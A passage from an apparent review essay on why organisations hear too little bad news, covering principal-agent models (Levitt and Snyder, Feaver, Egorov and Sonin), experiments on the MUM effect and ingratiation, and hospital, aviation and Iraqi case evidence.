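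But paying for cancelled projects also rewards slacking, because an agent who slacks has half of their projects cancelled, compared with a quarter for an agent who works hard. If the principal pays 6 for a success and 3 for a cancelled project, hard work raises the agent's expected pay by only 0.5, so the agent stops working. The principal has to double both payments to restore the incentive.

| Principal's policy | Pay for success | Pay if cancelled | Agent's expected pay | Expected return before pay | Left for the principal |
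|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 6 | – | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| Cancel below one-third | 8.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 20.15 | 14.65 |
| Cancel below one-half | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 21.25 | 12.75 |
| Cancel below one-half, accept slack work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.75 | 12.75 |

Returns before pay are highest if the principal cancels every project it expects to lose money on, but the agent's pay is then so high that the principal would do better to ignore warnings altogether. The principal does best by cancelling only projects whose chance of success is below about one-third. It then knowingly runs projects with chances between one-third and one-half, although a project with a 40% chance loses 10.2 on average. These losses are worth accepting because more of the agent's pay then depends on results, which gives the agent a reason to work.

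Levitt and Snyder prove that this pattern is general. Some cancellation is always better than none, but a principal who wants hard work should never cancel every losing project. Pay for a cancelled project can always lie between pay for failure and pay for success, so an agent who gives warning earns more than one who stays quiet and fails, but less than one who succeeds.

The agent must also believe that the principal will let the project run as promised. Once the agent has done the work and reported a 40% chance, the principal would save money by cancelling. If the agent expects this, the payments in the second row no longer produce honest reports. The agent would claim a better chance, since letting the project run is worth 3.24 to the agent and cancelling it only 2.7. If the principal cannot commit in advance, honest warning is possible only if the principal cancels every project with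 a chance below one-half and pays accordingly. In the example, that leaves the principal 12.75, so the principal prefers to hear no warnings and keep 13.

A principal can commit by letting the agent decide whether to stop a project. An agent who receives 2.7 for stopping a project and 8.1 for a success will stop exactly those projects whose chance of success is below one-third. Levitt and Snyder suggest that companies achieve something similar by moving a team off site with its own budget, and that a principal who is too busy to interfere may get the same benefit. They also mention *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of having workers find and solve problems themselves, which lets information reach superiors without their taking over.

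This is the most serious objection to simply rewarding candour, because it doesn't depend on the principal being vain or harsh. Even a principal who wants only the truth has to limit how generously they treat bad news and how readily they act on it. But the objection applies only when the news reflects on the agent's own effort. An auditor or outside consultant who had no part in a project has no such effort to conceal, although an auditor who has missed a fraud has a reason to hide it. Rewarding the planners of the Cuban landing for reporting that their own preparations had gone badly might have made them work less hard, but rewarding Schlesinger for objecting to the landing would not have.

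The result also depends on the principal being unable to observe effort. When work is easy to supervise, as a bank teller's is, the principal can watch it and has less need of bonuses. The principal could also let a tiny, random share of apparently doomed projects run and pay an enormous bonus for any that succeed. In theory this removes almost all of the loss, but the required bonus grows without limit.

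Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test their model, and their examples are suggestive at best. Honour codes and criminal courts treat people who confess more leniently than those who are caught, which fits the model's recommendation. They also suggest that police departments punish mistakes severely because a police chief may gain little from learning bad news early, and that the departments therefore hear little of it. This seems to conflict with the beginning of their article, which cites the apparent excessive force used against Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers as a case where early warning could have helped officials to calm public anger.

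### When a better adviser reveals less

A principal can also lose information by relying on an expert who dislikes what the principal will do with it. In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) model a political leader and an adviser, such as a government agency, who prefers policy to stay close to the status quo. The adviser receives verifiable evidence about which policy would best suit the circumstances, and earns a reward, such as a promotion or future influence, for revealing it. Losing the reward is in effect a penalty for withholding the evidence, and the leader never punishes the adviser for revealing it.

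Suppose the status quo is 0 and the best policy varies around it with a variance of 1. The leader loses the square of the gap between the chosen policy and the best one. The adviser wants no change and loses the square of any change, but receives 0.5 for revealing the finding. The adviser will therefore accept a change of up to about 0.71, whose square is 0.5.

How far the leader moves depends on how much they trust the finding. Suppose the leader moves a quarter of the way an imprecise adviser's finding indicates, and three-quarters of the way for a precise adviser's. If the finding is 1.5, the leader would move by 0.375 on the imprecise adviser's report and by 1.125 on the precise adviser's. The imprecise adviser reveals the finding and collects the reward, while the precise adviser keeps quiet.

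| | Imprecise adviser | Precise adviser |
|---|---|---|
| How often the adviser reveals a finding voluntarily | 84% | 59% |
| Reduction in the leader's expected loss from voluntary advice | 11% | 9% |
| Reduction if disclosure is compulsory and the adviser already has the finding | 25% | 75% |
| Reduction if disclosure is compulsory but the adviser can choose not to look | 25% | 0% |

The precise adviser hides the findings that would help the leader most, so the leader in this example does slightly better with the less precise one. If the reward for informing is large enough, the precise adviser is again the more useful of the two.

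The leader knows that silence means a finding far from the status quo, but not in which direction. A leader who doesn't know whether to raise or lower the policy does best to leave it alone, even knowing that a big change is needed. The earlier argument that hiding evidence is futile therefore doesn't apply. Vague statements don't help the adviser, because if the adviser says only that the finding is positive and below some limit, the leader assumes that it is at the limit.

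Compulsory disclosure solves the problem if the adviser already has the finding. But an adviser who can decide whether to investigate compares the reward of 0.5 with the expected loss from the change the finding will bring. That loss is 0.25 for the imprecise adviser and 0.75 for the precise one, so the precise adviser doesn't investigate. Under voluntary disclosure, both would investigate, because they could hide an awkward result. Denisenko and colleagues conclude that leaders should be most reluctant to compel disclosure when the agency is highly competent.

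They give the example of an intelligence chief who thinks assassinating terrorist leaders is a distraction. He may prefer not to find out where a target is, even at the risk of angering the head of government. That is shirking, but a later inquiry would find that he had concealed nothing.

The result depends on how the adviser's preferences differ from the leader's. In this model, they disagree more when the evidence supports a larger change. Denisenko and colleagues find that more competent advisers would reveal more if advisers always wanted policy a fixed distance above the leader's choice, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The effect of compulsory disclosure also depends on what advisers can choose. In Pei's model, advisers can adjust how precisely they investigate and never choose to learn something they would then conceal, so compelling them to disclose changes nothing. In Denisenko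 and colleagues' model, an adviser cannot credibly limit an investigation's precision and so avoids investigating entirely.

A leader could also promise to make only small changes, which would make disclosure less threatening to the adviser, but the promise would rule out a large change even when the evidence called for one. Consulting several agencies may not help much, because agencies that all favour the status quo would have reason to agree to keep quiet.

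### Monitoring, shirking and the friction of the 1990s

Feaver's agency theory of civil–military relations starts from a similar conflict, in which officers prefer a different policy from the one civilians have chosen. Feaver developed the theory out of a disagreement with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had argued that civilians control professional officers best by leaving them largely alone in military matters. According to Ashbrook, Feaver found that by many of Huntington's own measures American civilians had not done this during the Cold War, so he needed another explanation for why officers had obeyed.

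In his game, civilians first decide how intrusively to monitor the military, and they monitor less when monitoring is burdensome. Officers then decide whether to work or shirk. If civilians discover shirking, they decide whether to punish it.

Suppose an officer would gain 3 by shirking and lose 10 if punished. Civilians who monitor closely catch half of all shirking, those who monitor loosely catch a fifth, and both punish 80% of the cases they catch. The expected punishment is 4 under close monitoring and 1.6 under loose, so the officer works only when civilians monitor closely.

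Feaver applies the same reasoning to the quarrels between American civilians and officers after the Cold War. In his account, monitoring came to seem less burdensome, officers expected less punishment, and the gap widened between what civilians asked for and what the military preferred. In the example, easier monitoring would lead civilians to watch closely. But if they punished only 40% of the shirking they caught, the expected punishment would fall to 2, and a wider gap might raise the officer's gain from 3 to 5. The result is that officers shirk despite intrusive monitoring, so civilians keep finding resistance and officers keep complaining of interference. The Powell case that Bessner and Lorber study dates from the beginning of this period.

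According to the article *Agency Theory*, Michael Desch's 1999 book *Civilian Control of the Military* ties the strength of civilian control to the level of threat a country faces, with control weakest when the threat is lowest. This rival explanation does not rely on the game, but both predict friction after the end of the Cold War. Distinguishing between them would require comparing periods when the threat stayed the same but the likelihood of punishment changed.

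Only some forms of shirking involve dishonest advice. An officer who opposes an intervention can make a false report by exaggerating the number of troops it would need, or withhold information by leaving a cheaper option off the list he gives the president. If he leaks the plan to a newspaper or lobbies Congress, he may be shirking while telling the truth. Slow implementation is not advice, though the progress reports that explain the delay may well be false.

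An officer who exaggerates an estimate to make the principal give up a plan also slants the report in the opposite direction from a penalty for candour. A principal who worries only about flattery will miss this dishonesty and may even mistake it for courage.

The two penalties should therefore have opposite effects on honesty. A penalty for unwelcome advice pushes an officer away from his true estimate, whereas he can avoid a penalty for exaggerating by reporting that estimate. But to punish only exaggeration, civilians must be able to tell an exaggerated estimate from an honest one. Suppose 20 of 100 officers exaggerate and always report that an operation would need a large force. The other 80 report honestly, and 24 of them (30%) also conclude that it needs a large force. Civilians who punished every high estimate to deter shirking would punish more honest officers than dishonest ones,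 and so would discourage candour.

Closer monitoring helps only if it reveals how officers reached their estimates. A civilian staff can tell an exaggerated figure from an honest one if it can check the assumptions about terrain, supply and enemy strength, but not if it knows only that the military keeps giving discouraging answers.

### Commanders who cannot safely lose their jobs

Feaver's civilians can choose whether to punish, but some rulers cannot credibly promise not to punish. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, study a ruler who must decide after a battle whether to keep a general. The general has private information about whether conditions favour an attack, which is correct if he is competent and worthless if he is not. Neither he nor the ruler knows whether he is competent. An attack provides some evidence about his competence, but holding a defensive position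 provides none.

The ruler wants the best available commander, so a general won't believe a promise to keep him if a replacement looks better. This commitment problem exists in both democracies and dictatorships. An autocrat also can't guarantee what happens to a general after dismissal, because no court or law limits the punishment and a disgraced commander might join a coup.

Where dismissal means little more than retirement, a general who cares about the war follows his own judgement. Severe punishment can push him towards attacking or towards staying put, depending on his standing with the ruler. Suppose the ruler thinks the general is 60% likely to be competent and a replacement 50% likely, and that attacks succeed 75% of the time in favourable conditions and 25% of the time otherwise. If the general's information favours an attack, it has a 65% chance of success. A failure would lower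 the ruler's confidence in him to about 43%, less than in the replacement, so attacking carries a 35% risk of dismissal, while staying put carries none. If the attack is worth 2 to him and dismissal is a loss of 2, he attacks, because the expected loss is only 0.7. If dismissal means prison or death, a loss of 20, the expected loss is 7 and he stays put even though his information favours an attack.

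A general whom the ruler rates below the replacement faces the opposite pressure. If he stays put, he is certain to be dismissed, because he gives the ruler no reason to change their mind. If he attacks, he has some chance of keeping his command, perhaps because the battle changes the war so much that his skill no longer matters. Suppose an ill-advised attack would do damage that he counts as a loss of 3 and would lead to dismissal 60% of the time. If he counts dismissal as a loss of 2, his expected loss is 2 from staying put and 4.2 from attacking, so he stays put and accepts dismissal. If he counts dismissal as a loss of 20, his expected loss is 20 from staying put and 15 from attacking, so he attacks against his own judgement.

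Kedziora and Stone use this to explain why autocracies' military problems can get worse so quickly. A first defeat, possibly due to bad luck, lowers the ruler's opinion of the generals. The generals then take reckless risks to keep their commands, which leads to further defeats. The ruler learns little from this, because generals who always wait or always attack no longer reveal what they know.

The paper offers the model as a reason why democracies win more of their wars. It uses Hitler's and Churchill's generals as illustrations but acknowledges Rommel as a striking counter-example, so the historical support needs separate examination. The model usefully distinguishes losing a job from what happens afterwards. A leader may dismiss commanders often and still get honest judgement from them, provided they can expect a safe retirement.

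### Leaders who prefer loyal advisers to competent ones

A ruler can also respond to the danger of bad advice by choosing different advisers. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Their paper *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) argues that a competent subordinate is riskier because he is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed. Weak rulers therefore hire mediocre but loyal people. Punishment can't remove the danger, since a dictator can punish a traitor only after surviving the plot.

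In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) build this into a longer model of how dictatorships decline. A dictator doesn't know whether the regime is in danger and appoints a lieutenant to find out. If the lieutenant warns of danger, the dictator takes costly precautions and survives. But an opponent may offer the lieutenant a reward for saying that all is well.

Suppose the regime is in danger half the time, a loyal lieutenant earns 1, and a liar whose dictator survives loses 3. A lieutenant whose information is right 60% of the time can never be very confident that the regime will fall, so he will lie only for a reward above 3.67. One whose information is right 90% of the time fears punishment less and will lie for any reward above 1.44.

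The dictator may therefore be safer with a lieutenant who sometimes gets things wrong. If the opponent's offers follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, a dictator whose lieutenant is always right loses power in 18% of struggles, always through betrayal. With a lieutenant who is right 85% of the time, the dictator loses power in only 15%, about half of them through betrayal and half through honest mistakes. A more competent lieutenant still saves the dictator from unnecessary precautions. The worse the consequences of losing power, the less competent a lieutenant the dictator chooses.

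If a leader has executed opponents, a successor has good reason to execute that leader, who might otherwise return to power and do it again. Each act of repression therefore reduces the immediate threat but raises the stakes of the next struggle, so the leader chooses less competent advisers and makes more mistakes. A dictator who appoints two lieutenants can risk choosing better-informed ones, because each is less sure that a plot will succeed and needs a larger reward to join it. Even then, the dictator chooses less competent people when the stakes are higher.

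*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) also models a subordinate whose job is both to protect the dictator and to carry out another task, such as economic policy. It examines how the subordinate's prospects elsewhere affect his loyalty.

The connection to the invasion of Ukraine is looser than Egorov and Sonin's title suggests. The lieutenant in their model lies because he expects to profit from the dictator's fall. Egorov and Sonin attribute disasters like the invasion to inner circles that failed to warn of the consequences, after years in which the leader had chosen people for loyalty. They do not claim that anyone tricked Vladimir Putin into invading. They also write that Putin ignored expert advice that didn't fully support the invasion, a different problem that more competent advisers would not by themselves have solved.

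Selection of this kind is hard to detect from the advice alone. A leader who has replaced every knowledgeable sceptic may hear only sincere opinions, so comparing what the remaining advisers say with what they believe would show no distortion. Promising not to punish candour would change little, because these advisers have no unwelcome advice to give. To detect the selection, a researcher would have to look at who left, who replaced them and what the replacements knew.

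| Model | What brings a penalty | What the agent does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt and Snyder | Failure without warning | Hides bad signs if a warning pays too little; slacks if it pays too much | Pay more for a warning than for failure but less than for success; commit to letting some losing projects run |
| Denisenko and colleagues | Silence, through the loss of a reward | Hides findings that would bring large changes; doesn't investigate if disclosure is compulsory and the changes would cost too much | Increase the reward for informing; compel disclosure only from less competent advisers |
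| Feaver | Shirking that civilians detect | Works if the expected punishment exceeds the gain; otherwise may exaggerate, leak or delay | Monitor how officers reach their estimates, and punish slanted advice reliably without punishing honest objections |
| Kedziora and Stone | Loss of command, followed by severe treatment | Never attacks if the ruler rates him above the replacement; always attacks if rated below | Guarantee dismissed commanders' safety through law |
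| Egorov and Sonin | False reassurance, but only if the leader survives | Lies if competent and well enough rewarded; the leader therefore appoints less competent people | Make losing power less dangerous; consult more than one adviser |

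## Laboratory experiments and workplace records of people reporting bad news

In nearly all of the models above, the agent has something to lose by reporting bad news. Experiments with volunteers show that people hesitate even when they have almost nothing to lose, so a harsh superior may not be the reason an organisation hears too little bad news.

### Reluctance when nobody threatens the messenger

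In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this hesitation the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". They wanted to show that unpleasant news alone could cause it. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to rule out other causes: how the recipient had treated the messenger before, any role relationship between them, the messenger's own connection with the news, and obvious rewards or punishments for delivering it.

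Volunteers in one experiment had good or bad news to pass on to someone called Glen. They were less willing to bring it up unasked when they expected Glen to find it unpleasant, but all but one delivered it once Glen prompted them, according to a student's summary of the experiment (Vaswani, 2014). A superior who asks a direct question may therefore learn a good deal that nobody would have brought up unasked, at least when the answer can't hurt the person giving it.

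Later experiments disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), one woman in each of 165 pairs gave the other good or bad news while researchers timed her response. The MUM effect appeared among both friends and strangers, and the results better fitted self-presentation, the explanation that messengers worry about how they will look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people who had good or bad news to give after the recipient contacted them in person, by text message or by email. People were again most reluctant to give bad news, but the channel made no difference. These results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern for appearances.

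Gehle and von Siemens's model includes both motives, which need different remedies. A superior can reassure people that bluntness won't count against them, but this does little for someone who simply dislikes causing pain.

*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a much older field experiment, in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned cards with good news more often than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Finders had no reason to expect to meet the recipient, so fear of a penalty or an awkward conversation can hardly explain the difference.

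### What recipients think of the messenger

Messengers have some reason to worry about how they appear. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people judge someone who brings them bad news. In a preregistered laboratory experiment, the news was the result of a random draw. Big Think describes one version, in which participants could win an extra $2 if a research assistant picked the right number. Participants found the messenger less likeable when the news was bad, although the messenger plainly had no influence on the draw.

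Earlier studies had found that people dislike those who criticise them. The British Psychological Society notes in its digest of the research that this dislike could be justified, because a critic may be biased. It would be unreasonable, however, to suspect bias in someone who only announces the result of a draw.

Recipients disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and their dislike was correlated with a mistaken belief that the messenger meant harm. John and colleagues then varied the messenger's motives separately from the news. Recipients disliked the messenger less when they learned that the messenger wished them well, which suggests that beliefs about motive partly cause the dislike.

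These experiments measured likeability, not dismissal or lost pay, and nobody had to keep working with the messenger afterwards. Even so, they show that a principal can begin to penalize agents without intending to, since a leader who sincerely asks for candour may still come to like the candid adviser a little less. The effect is strongest for unexpected news, which a principal most needs because it changes their beliefs the most.

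### Agreeing with whoever assigns the pay

Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014), in *Ingratiation*, let the recipient of a message decide the messenger's pay. In their experiment, 500 students in Lyon first rated a naïve painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and a proposal to give illegal immigrants legal status, each on a scale from 1 to 100. The students then played in groups of four that changed every round. Three were workers, who each answered two general-knowledge questions. The fourth was their superior, who had to give one worker 10 points and the other two 5 points each, a difference worth about 28 euro cents. In most versions the superior earned 12 points whatever happened, and so had no financial reason to favour anyone.

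In the main version, each worker saw the superior's opinion on one topic and could privately change their own opinion before the superior saw it. The superior knew that workers could do this but not whether they had. In a comparison version, workers could still change their opinions, but a random draw decided who got the 10 points. The table shows how often workers moved towards the superior's opinion, as a share of cases where the two opinions initially differed.

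| Who assigns the pay | Change to the main version | Moved closer | Didn't move | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | None | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Superior | More quiz questions, the same for all three workers | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| Superior | Superior's pay rises with the workers' quiz scores | 59% | 32% | 8% |
| Superior | Changing an opinion costs 1 point | 30% | 64% | 6% |
| Random draw | None | 32% | 60% | 9% |
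| Random draw | Changing an opinion costs 1 point | 4% | 95% | 1% |

The superior's control over pay accounts for about 25 percentage points of the agreement (57% less 32%). Even when they had nothing to gain, 32% of workers moved closer to the superior's view, perhaps because they liked to conform or had no firm opinion of the painting. Counting all 57% as flattery would therefore more than double the estimate.

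When participants lost a point for changing an opinion, agreement fell by nearly half, but the gap between the two versions hardly changed, at 26 percentage points (30% minus 4%). Robin and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces ingratiation. If the gap is a fair measure of strategic agreement, however, the penalty mostly removed harmless conformity and left the flattery in place.

Superiors rewarded agreement. When workers couldn't change their opinions, having the closest opinion raised a worker's chance of getting the 10 points by 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for having the best quiz score. When superiors knew that workers could change their opinions, the effect of having the closest opinion fell to 10 percentage points. Superiors discounted agreement that might be insincere, but not entirely. Of the 71 superiors whose choices Robin and colleagues could classify, 21 rewarded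 only quiz scores, 11 only opinions and 24 both, while 15 rewarded neither. Workers couldn't tell which kind of superior they faced, and they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

Paying superiors according to their workers' scores led them to give more weight to the quiz, but they still rewarded workers whose opinions were close to their own. Robin and colleagues conclude that such pay can reduce both favouritism and ingratiation. Their figures support the claim about favouritism but not the one about ingratiation, because workers moved their opinions towards those of a superior on this kind of pay about as often as before.

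On immigration, workers were especially likely to move closer to their superior's opinion if they were more conservative than the superior, but not if they were less conservative. This fits Morris's model, in which advisers avoid the opinion that would make them look suspect. The pattern also appeared when a random draw decided the pay, so some workers seem to have cared what the superior thought of them even when it couldn't affect their earnings.

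No decision depended on these opinions, and a preference for reggae can't be right or wrong. The experiment shows how readily people agree with someone who controls a very small reward, but it doesn't measure how much a superior loses from such agreement when the opinion concerns a bridge or a battle plan.

### Withheld evidence and unexpected honesty

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game between senders and receivers to test the argument that hiding verifiable evidence is futile because receivers will treat silence as bad news. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed, which showed why the prediction failed. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. Senders who withheld more expected receivers to react mildly, and these expectations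 were accurate on average.

An invented example shows how this keeps bad news hidden. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the seller earns more the higher the buyer's guess. If buyers guess 2.6 when the seller says nothing, sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. Their average quality is 1.5, so buyers guess 1.1 too high. If buyers learned the true quality after each round, they would lower their guess to 1.5. Sellers with a 2 would then earn more by disclosing it, and only sellers with a 1 would stay silent.

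Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Most superiors also lack this feedback, since they seldom find out what their staff decided not to mention. On this evidence, employees who keep quiet about a problem are often right to expect that nobody will infer much from their silence.

In experiments on cheap talk, people reveal more than theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's model in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Compared with the model's most informative equilibrium, senders' messages contained more information about the true state, and receivers relied on them more. Average payoffs were still very close to the equilibrium prediction.

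According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments support the theory's prediction that senders convey less as their interests move further from the receiver's. But where the theory predicts a few coarse messages, such as "poor" and "good", senders add something to the true number. A receiver who has noticed the habit can subtract the same amount.

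Lafky, Lai and Lim contrast two explanations. The first is that senders are averse to lying, for example because it makes them feel guilty. This aversion would limit their exaggeration, just as it limited the manager who understated a project's delay. The second is that people reason only a step or two ahead. Models of limited reasoning usually start from a sender who tells the truth. More sophisticated senders go a round or two into the escalation in which senders exaggerate and receivers correct for it. If most people stop early, their messages still contain much of the truth, even if they have no scruples about lying.

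Cai and Wang attributed their results to limited reasoning, so their experiment doesn't establish that people are averse to lying. *Cheap Talk Games* gives further reason to think the game's difficulty matters. The same Taiwanese participants played a game with five possible states and a simpler one with three. They revealed more than the theory predicts in both, but came closer to the prediction in the simpler game. Their aversion to lying was presumably the same in both, although having only three states also leaves less room for a modest exaggeration.

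Robin and colleagues found some evidence of scruples. Students were less likely to change an opinion they had rated as important, by about 3 percentage points for each step on a ten-point scale. More than a third of workers who disagreed with their superior kept their opinion even though they could change it for free.

Laboratory experiments may overstate how honest experienced staff will be, depending on why participants are more honest than expected. Scruples may last a whole career, but people who are honest only because they haven't thought through the game will learn to play it more strategically. Students who meet a new partner each round have little time to do so, while an employee may have ten years to study one boss.

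### What a hospital's error count measures

Laboratory researchers know the truth and can compare each report with it, but in a workplace the report is often the only evidence that anything happened. The number of reported errors is the number made multiplied by the share that people reveal. If staff on one hospital ward make 20 errors and report 80% of them, the ward's records show 16. If staff on another ward make 40 and report 10%, its records show 4, and it looks four times as safe as the first.

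Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors, but found that they had more on record. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her 1996 study of eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their unit and its nurse manager, and 159 replied.

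Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly also had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The relationship became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for the severity of patients' illness, which counts against the explanation that these units simply had sicker patients. Harm from drugs that involved no human error was unrelated to leadership. This also counts against that explanation, since sicker patients would presumably have had more of these unavoidable reactions too.

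Her best evidence for honesty comes from dividing the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because staff volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also turned up in the charts. Good managers would produce this pattern if they affected willingness to report more than the number of mistakes. But with only eight units, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats the two correlations as independent puts the gap at about 1.2 standard errors, well short of the usual standard of two.

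A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, observed each unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking was close to the ranking by recorded errors, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports Edmondson's view that this openness is a trait of small groups, not whole organisations, because it differed between wards of the same hospital. If so, a hospital-wide policy of openness may do little for a nurse whose manager is harsh.

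The survey questions most directly about punishment gave weaker results. Willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55. An item on whether the unit holds mistakes against people, scored so that a higher number meant less blame, correlated with it at 0.44. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that actual and detected errors are "confounded inextricably". She claimed only that willingness to report varies with how open staff think their leaders are, and treated the idea that open units also make fewer mistakes as speculation.

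A second, independent source can partly separate how many errors a unit makes from how honestly staff report them. Suppose chart reviewers find 30 errors in a unit, and staff had reported 6 of them. If the two sources find errors independently, staff report about a fifth of all errors, so if they reported 10 in total, the unit made about 50. Independence is a strong assumption in a hospital, because serious errors are easy for everyone to notice, and staff who hide mistakes may also leave them off the charts they write.

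In studies that compared staff reports with independent counts, staff had reported only a tiny share of incidents. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which independent review found 1,000 errors for each one that staff had reported. In another study, computerised monitoring found 81 harmful drug events for each report. At that ratio, staff could double the official count by reporting two events instead of one, with no change in patient safety.

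Researchers nevertheless interpret counts of reported errors in opposite ways. Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,033 nurses and 78 nurse managers to study the benefits of combining trust in the manager with safer working practices for reported medication errors. Fewer reports are a benefit only if they mean safer care, whereas Edmondson took more reports as a sign of trust. In a unit with a trusted manager, nurses could both make fewer errors and report more of those they make, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the count.

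Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* describes a more carefully timed survey of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals. The researchers first asked whether head nurses' actions matched what they told their staff about safety, then examined error reporting six months later. The delay makes it less likely that a recent error influenced the nurses' opinion of their leader. But like the other hospital studies, this one asked staff about their superior. The researchers did not assign head nurses to respond well or badly to bad news, so the teams may have differed in many other ways.

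### Immunity for pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation authorities have changed the consequences of reporting, and because the dates of the changes are known, cause and effect are easier to judge. One of Denmark's two changes came in 1997, when its freedom of information act forced the civil aviation authority to reveal the contents of pilots' and operators' occurrence reports. Christensen (2007), in a presentation for the authority, says that half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996. By 2000, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people in the industry were also worried that controllers were not reporting cases where aircraft came too close together, for fear of sanctions.

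In 2001 Denmark's parliament made it compulsory for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics to report safety incidents, and those who didn't could be fined. Anyone who reported within 72 hours was protected from prosecution and discipline over the incident, and revealing a reporter's identity became an offence. The Danish paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the results of the first two years. Reports of flight incidents rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all types, and about 870 of them (24%) came under a new air traffic control heading, for a type of incident that people hadn't reported before.

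The 75% rise is less impressive given the earlier fall. If flight reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the new law, a 75% rise would have brought them to only about seven-eighths of the 1996 level. Much of the improvement may have been a recovery from the 1997 disclosures. The new air traffic reports can't be a recovery if nobody had filed such reports before.

The law also changed several things at once. In terms of the earlier worked example, it lowered P, the penalty for speaking, and raised D, the penalty for silence. It probably also raised t, the chance that someone notices the silence, because pilots had to report situations that controllers had caused. A controller whose mistake appeared in a pilot's report kept immunity only by reporting it too. The authority also issued lists of what to report. The Danish figures show that these changes worked together, but not how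 much of the rise in reports came from immunity and how much from the threat of a fine.

More reports could also mean more incidents, if removing punishment makes people careless. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, quotes the American Law Institute's view that the prospect of punishment gives people an additional motive to take care. It also quotes the reply that someone who doesn't notice a risk can't be deterred from taking it. In Levitt and Snyder's model, generous treatment of bad news similarly weakens agents' incentive to avoid bad outcomes. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the Danish figures, because flying would have had to become far more dangerous within two years. It could still account for a small part of the rise, and only an independent count of incidents, for instance from radar recordings, could show whether it did.

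A Dutch case comes closer to testing punishment alone. In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Flight International reported that the authorities prosecuted three controllers in 2000. The court found that they bore some blame but imposed no punishment. The aviation journalist Moxon reported that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports, and the head of the Dutch air traffic service said, "We are still suffering because of it". The prosecution might have made controllers more careful, but it is unlikely to have halved the number of incidents. The figure comes from the service itself, which had an interest in keeping its staff out of court. Still, because the court imposed no punishment, the controllers' colleagues seem to have reacted to the trial itself.

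Neither country's controllers could expect complete immunity. The Danish law excludes accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse, and employers can still retrain a controller or withdraw a certificate if a report reveals a lack of skill. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, NASA, rather than the regulator, collects the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid the penalty, but not the finding of a violation.

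Exceptions like these again raise the question of what a principal may punish. GAIN Working Group E warns against policies that judge people by how badly a mistake turned out, because nobody fully controls the outcome. It recommends asking whether an equally competent colleague might have done the same in the circumstances. That test is fairer, but people have to guess its result before they decide whether to report, and in Denmark they have 72 hours to do so. The exclusion of accidents probably deters few reports, since an accident is hard to hide. The exclusion of gross negligence could deter more, because a controller may fear that an investigator will call an ordinary lapse gross negligence.

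## Military case histories

Saddam Hussein's officials feared for their lives, whereas the air traffic controllers in Denmark and the Netherlands feared a fine or a trial. After American forces captured Baghdad in April 2003, researchers could read the regime's files and ask its generals what they had told Saddam.

### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

The American military commissioned a two-year study of Saddam Hussein's regime. It drew on interviews with dozens of captured leaders and on hundreds of thousands of official documents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), the resulting book, describes a government in which people at every level expected severe punishment for bringing bad news. When Saddam produced a new plan for defending Iraq that made no military sense, nearly all his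 generals applauded it. Once the invasion began, commanders at the front reported one success after another. Iraq's information minister, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahaf, was largely repeating what Iraq's leaders were hearing from the front when he announced the victories that made him a joke abroad.

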